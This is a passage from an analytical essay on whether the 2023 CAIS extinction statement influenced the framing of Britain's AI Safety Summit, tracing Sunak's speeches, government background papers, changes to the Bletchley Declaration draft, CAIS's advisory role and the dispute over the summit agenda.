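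Other observers thought that Sunak was pursuing British or personal interests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leading on AI safety was plainly in Britain's interest. He called the summit "something of a coup", since few people would have expected the country to play such a role during the Brexit crisis. He also pointed out that Britain had not bid for the summit as countries bid for the Olympic Games, and he thought there would have been no such meeting without the British initiative.

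Britain also had an economic motive for the summit. The article in ITPro Today valued the country's AI market at more than $21 billion and said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both opened London offices within the past year. Many researchers and campaigners told its reporters that Sunak was courting technology companies while the economy drifted towards recession. The summit's organisers were open about this motive. In his PoliticsHome article, Clifford wrote that Britain's leadership on safety was "already attracting cutting-edge talent and investment" from the leading AI companies. He told MPs that when people asked him why an investor would emphasise safety over innovation, as they often had, he answered that people would adopt only safe AI.

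These motives explain why Sunak would want a summit, but not why he wanted one about safety in May when his government had been so relaxed in March. Britain had already left the European Union by March and was just as keen on investment then. Something in those weeks made safety look like the right subject, and the extinction statement could have played some part in that. But the interests that Martin and the others describe make it less likely that the statement was necessary, because a prime minister looking for an international role in AI would probably have found another occasion.

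Sunak may also have had personal motives. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) wrote that the effort behind the summit suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps the other on his future, since some people expected him to look for a job in Silicon Valley if he lost the next election. He lost, and Anthropic and Microsoft later took him on as an adviser. This lends Gill's suggestion some support, but it reveals little about Sunak's motives in May 2023, because a former prime minister who had hosted the first AI safety summit would have been useful to those companies whatever his reasons for holding it.

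## What the government's and the summit's texts show

Whether the extinction statement shaped the summit's framing depends less on Sunak's motives in May 2023 than on whether that autumn's texts show its influence. The word "existential" is weak evidence of this, because Sunak and the three company heads had already used it in their joint statement of 24 May. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is better evidence, because officials borrowed it for the announcement of 7 June and Sunak used it again in the week before the summit.

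### Sunak's speech of 26 October

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) listed the risks of AI. He began with weapons, terrorism and crime, and ended with "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. When he reached that last risk, he quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts".

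But he immediately added that this was not a risk people needed to be "losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. Still, he said, because so many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves warning of such risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He said he was doing so that day in three ways, the second of which was the summit.

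Sunak's October speech is the closest he came to giving the statement as a reason for the summit. But the third of his three ways was a plan to spread the benefits of AI, with a supercomputer and £100 million for using AI against incurable diseases. A fear of extinction doesn't explain a medical research fund, so the sentence looks like a speechwriter's transition from the risks to the policies. Sunak also gave the speech more than four months after announcing the summit in June, so it shows that he knew the statement and found it useful by October, but not why he had called the summit.

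The speech is much better evidence for the framing version of the claim. Sunak chose to quote the CAIS sentence, though he could have raised superintelligence without quoting anyone. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that this speech had "framed the Summit discussion". But it described the speech as being about the speed of AI and its economic and social consequences, and did not mention extinction.

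The headline of the Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) ended "Sunak warns", although the article made clear that he was quoting other people. Anyone who saw only the headline would have thought that the prime minister had adopted the statement as his own view.

He came closer to doing that at Bletchley. The National (2023) reported that, when he opened a meeting on 2 November, he said there was a case that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", and that this was why leaders had to act. He again said that people in the industry disagreed. This time he named no source for the comparison, which suggests that it had become part of how he usually talked about AI.

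In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said he had called the summit because new technology brings "new fears and new dangers" that leaders ought to address. That reason is too general to count for or against the claim that the extinction statement led to the summit. He listed risks ranging from bias and misinformation to losing control of AI completely, and the scientist he quoted was Stephen Hawking.

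### The background papers

In the week before the summit, the UK government also published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on AI risk for the participants. One of its more than 270 footnotes quotes the extinction statement in full. Officials cited the statement, along with the concerns of Hinton and Bengio, to show that many experts thought humans could lose control of advanced AI permanently and catastrophically. The statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction, so the officials added loss of control as the mechanism. They also wrote that many other experts considered such a loss of control very unlikely, and called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

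The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) came from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. Its staff wrote that "loud and contentious debate" about existential risk had led to calls for governments to treat it as a global priority, and the first source they cited was the CAIS statement. They cited a paper by Hendrycks and his colleagues for how a catastrophe might happen. They also warned that commercial incentives were "highly likely to influence" what industry leaders said about AI in public and in private.

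The Office had started this research in April, so the statement can't be the reason the government was studying the future risks of frontier AI. It may still have affected how much space the work, which ended in September, gave to existential risk.

The annex concludes that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), misused or poorly controlled. Nearly the same sentence appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries of the first day's roundtable discussions. So the summit's most direct language about existential risk came from civil servants who had read the CAIS statement among well over a hundred other sources. This gives some support to the framing version, although saying that a threat can't be ruled out is much weaker than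 calling it a global priority.

### The drafting of the Bletchley Declaration

While Sunak's staff were preparing his speech, British diplomats were negotiating the text that became the Bletchley Declaration. Bloomberg reporters Milligan and Deutsch (2023) saw a draft dated 16 October, which they described in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The draft referred to the potential for "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of frontier models. The final text refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from the models' "most significant capabilities".

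Replacing "significant" with "serious" makes little difference, and "serious" is if anything stronger. But the negotiators also removed "dangerous" from several passages. They changed "must" to "should" in a sentence saying that AI must be safe and trustworthy, and they asked for "appropriate" rather than "clear" ways of measuring what models can do.

The passage on control changed the most. In the draft, the risk was that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text has only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Many people who fear extinction from AI have in mind a system that seeks influence, so the negotiators cut the passage closest to that fear.

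The missing words are nearly identical to a sentence in the British discussion paper, so British officials probably wrote them and another government probably objected. The European Commission probably wasn't the one that objected, since Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted the agreed approach to cover advanced systems and loss of control. Clifford would not discuss the negotiations with the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He did say that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", just before praising the decision to include China.

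Governments agreed the final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 1 November. Its sentence on catastrophic harm is the one that people most often compare with the CAIS statement, but the two have little in common:

| | Extinction statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Humanity, by implication | Not specified |
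| Which systems | AI in general | Frontier AI models |
| What harm | Extinction | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| How it happens | Not specified | Deliberately or by accident |
| Comparison | Pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| What should follow | Reducing the risk as a "global priority" | Urgent work to understand the risks and possible responses |

The Declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it does not mention pandemics or nuclear war. The particular areas of concern it names are cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The governments promised to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether to act at all.

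The Declaration also discusses everyday harms before it turns to frontier AI, in a paragraph on the risks of AI in areas such as housing, employment, education, health and justice. The governments listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, human rights and deceptive content among the matters they needed to address, and called all of these "critically important" and urgent. Someone who had never heard of the extinction statement would probably take the Declaration for a general text on AI policy with a long passage about the most advanced models.

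None of the CAIS statement's vocabulary survived in the one text that every government accepted, though some should have if the statement had strongly shaped the summit's language. The word "catastrophic" is not evidence of CAIS's influence, because researchers and officials had long used it for all kinds of disaster. The missing vocabulary isn't decisive, since Britain may have wanted stronger language than China, India or Brazil would accept. But even the parts of the October draft that Bloomberg published, which were presumably closer to what Britain wanted, did not mention extinction.

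### Catastrophe and extinction

Very few catastrophes would cause human extinction. When Clifford explained the Declaration to MPs, his example of a catastrophic risk was that AI could help a terrorist build a bioweapon that would previously have been out of reach. Such an attack might kill thousands or even millions of people and still leave billions alive. It would also require neither superintelligence nor a loss of human control. A minister who dismissed the idea of rogue AI could therefore sign the Declaration in good faith.

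"Existential" is also a broader term than "extinction". The Government Office for Science defined an existential risk as one of extinction or societal collapse, and people might survive a collapse. So the government's references to existential risk, including the one in the May joint statement, did not necessarily mean human extinction.

Some reporters missed the difference. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) said the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The reporter added the words "to humanity". The countries' own sentence also covers a terrible attack on one city, but the added words bring it close to the CAIS statement. In The New York Times, Satariano and Specia's *Global leaders warn AI could cause 'catastrophic' harm* quoted the sentence accurately and noted that the governments had set no specific policy goals. Reports like Silicon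 UK's make the framing version of the claim look stronger than it is, because a reader would conclude that 28 countries had endorsed the extinction statement five months after it came out.

The Declaration created no formal obligations, and Clifford told the MPs that it was "not a treaty". The summit's agreement with AI companies on testing new models was not binding either, and the companies could in theory have abandoned it the next day. Governments could therefore accept an alarming word without any legal obligation, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were alarmed. It is more telling that someone softened the draft anyway.

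### CAIS as an adviser

CAIS could also have influenced the summit directly, through its work with the taskforce. CAIS described itself as "one of the primary technical advisors" on the science track. In a progress report of 7 September, the taskforce, newly renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), confirmed the collaboration but described a more modest role for CAIS. Hendrycks and his team would help it before the summit "to interface with and enable the broader scientific community", which sounds more like liaison than advice on what the summit should discuss.

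CAIS was also one of several partners. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on social ones. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to its chairman, Hogarth (2023). *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the technology trade association techUK, names nine of them, including CAIS. The taskforce didn't single CAIS out, but "one of the primary technical advisors" may still be a fair description, since partners can differ widely in how much they do.

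The taskforce also had personal connections to CAIS and its extinction statement. It had hired at least one researcher who had worked at CAIS. Krueger, who had first proposed the statement, helped plan the taskforce's research before the summit. Bengio, the most eminent signatory after Hinton, sat on the taskforce's advisory board and later agreed to lead the international scientific report that the summit commissioned.

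The taskforce's research reached the participants. The AI Safety Institute, its successor, recalled that the summit "kicked off with a series of demonstrations" by the taskforce, and Emran Mian told the MPs that the taskforce's early findings had animated all the roundtables on safety. People close to the extinction statement therefore had a better opportunity to influence what ministers heard than the statement itself, a single sentence published in May, could have given them.

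This supports the framing version if officials chose CAIS because the statement had made it famous, since the statement would then have influenced the summit indirectly. But few organisations did this kind of technical work in 2023, and Mian described the ones that the government relied on as "quite a small set". Hendrycks and Krueger were already established researchers in the field, so the taskforce would probably have approached them even without the statement.

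The dates also limit what CAIS could have changed. The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, three days before the taskforce announced the partnership. CAIS may have given informal advice over the summer, but the objectives don't read as if it had written them. They cover understanding the risks of frontier AI, working together on safety and showing what AI can do for good, and none mentions extinction.

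### The dispute over the agenda

Many critics thought that the summit focused too much on doom. On its first day Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London and described an imaginary old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. Michael Frank quoted her in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He reported that civil rights and labour groups feared that policymakers were abandoning their causes, and that some people saw the summit's narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had captured the subject of AI safety. Most of the campaign groups that came to London for the summit were not invited to it and met at the British Library instead.

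The organisers replied that they had never excluded these subjects. Clifford told the MPs that one of the taskforce's demonstrations was about bias and social harms. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Mian said that the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about existential risk was "massively oversold". Some of the critics' natural allies did attend the summit, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both work on the harms AI does to people now.

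The list of roundtables partly supports both sides. Four of the eight were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. The session on society covered crime, elections and inequality, so the organisers were right that these topics had a place. But it was one of the four sessions on risk, and Clifford conceded to the MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk". He also said governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues.

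The critics were therefore right about the emphasis, though "doom" is a poor name for most of it. The misuse session covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Only the session on loss of control dealt directly with the kind of danger people usually associate with the extinction statement, and its summary is cautious. Participants agreed that "current models do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control. They did suggest that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development, which was closer to the March pause letter than to the CAIS statement. Participants in the session on society used "existential" more freely, to describe the threat that AI already posed to democracy and human rights.

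This agenda is consistent with the framing version, but a government that had never seen the statement could have set the same one. British intelligence agencies had their own reasons to worry about weapons and cyberattacks, and officials wanted a subject that the G7 had not already taken, as White explained. The statement is most likely to have made a difference to the loss-of-control session, because a cautious minister would have found that topic the most embarrassing to put in front of 28 governments.
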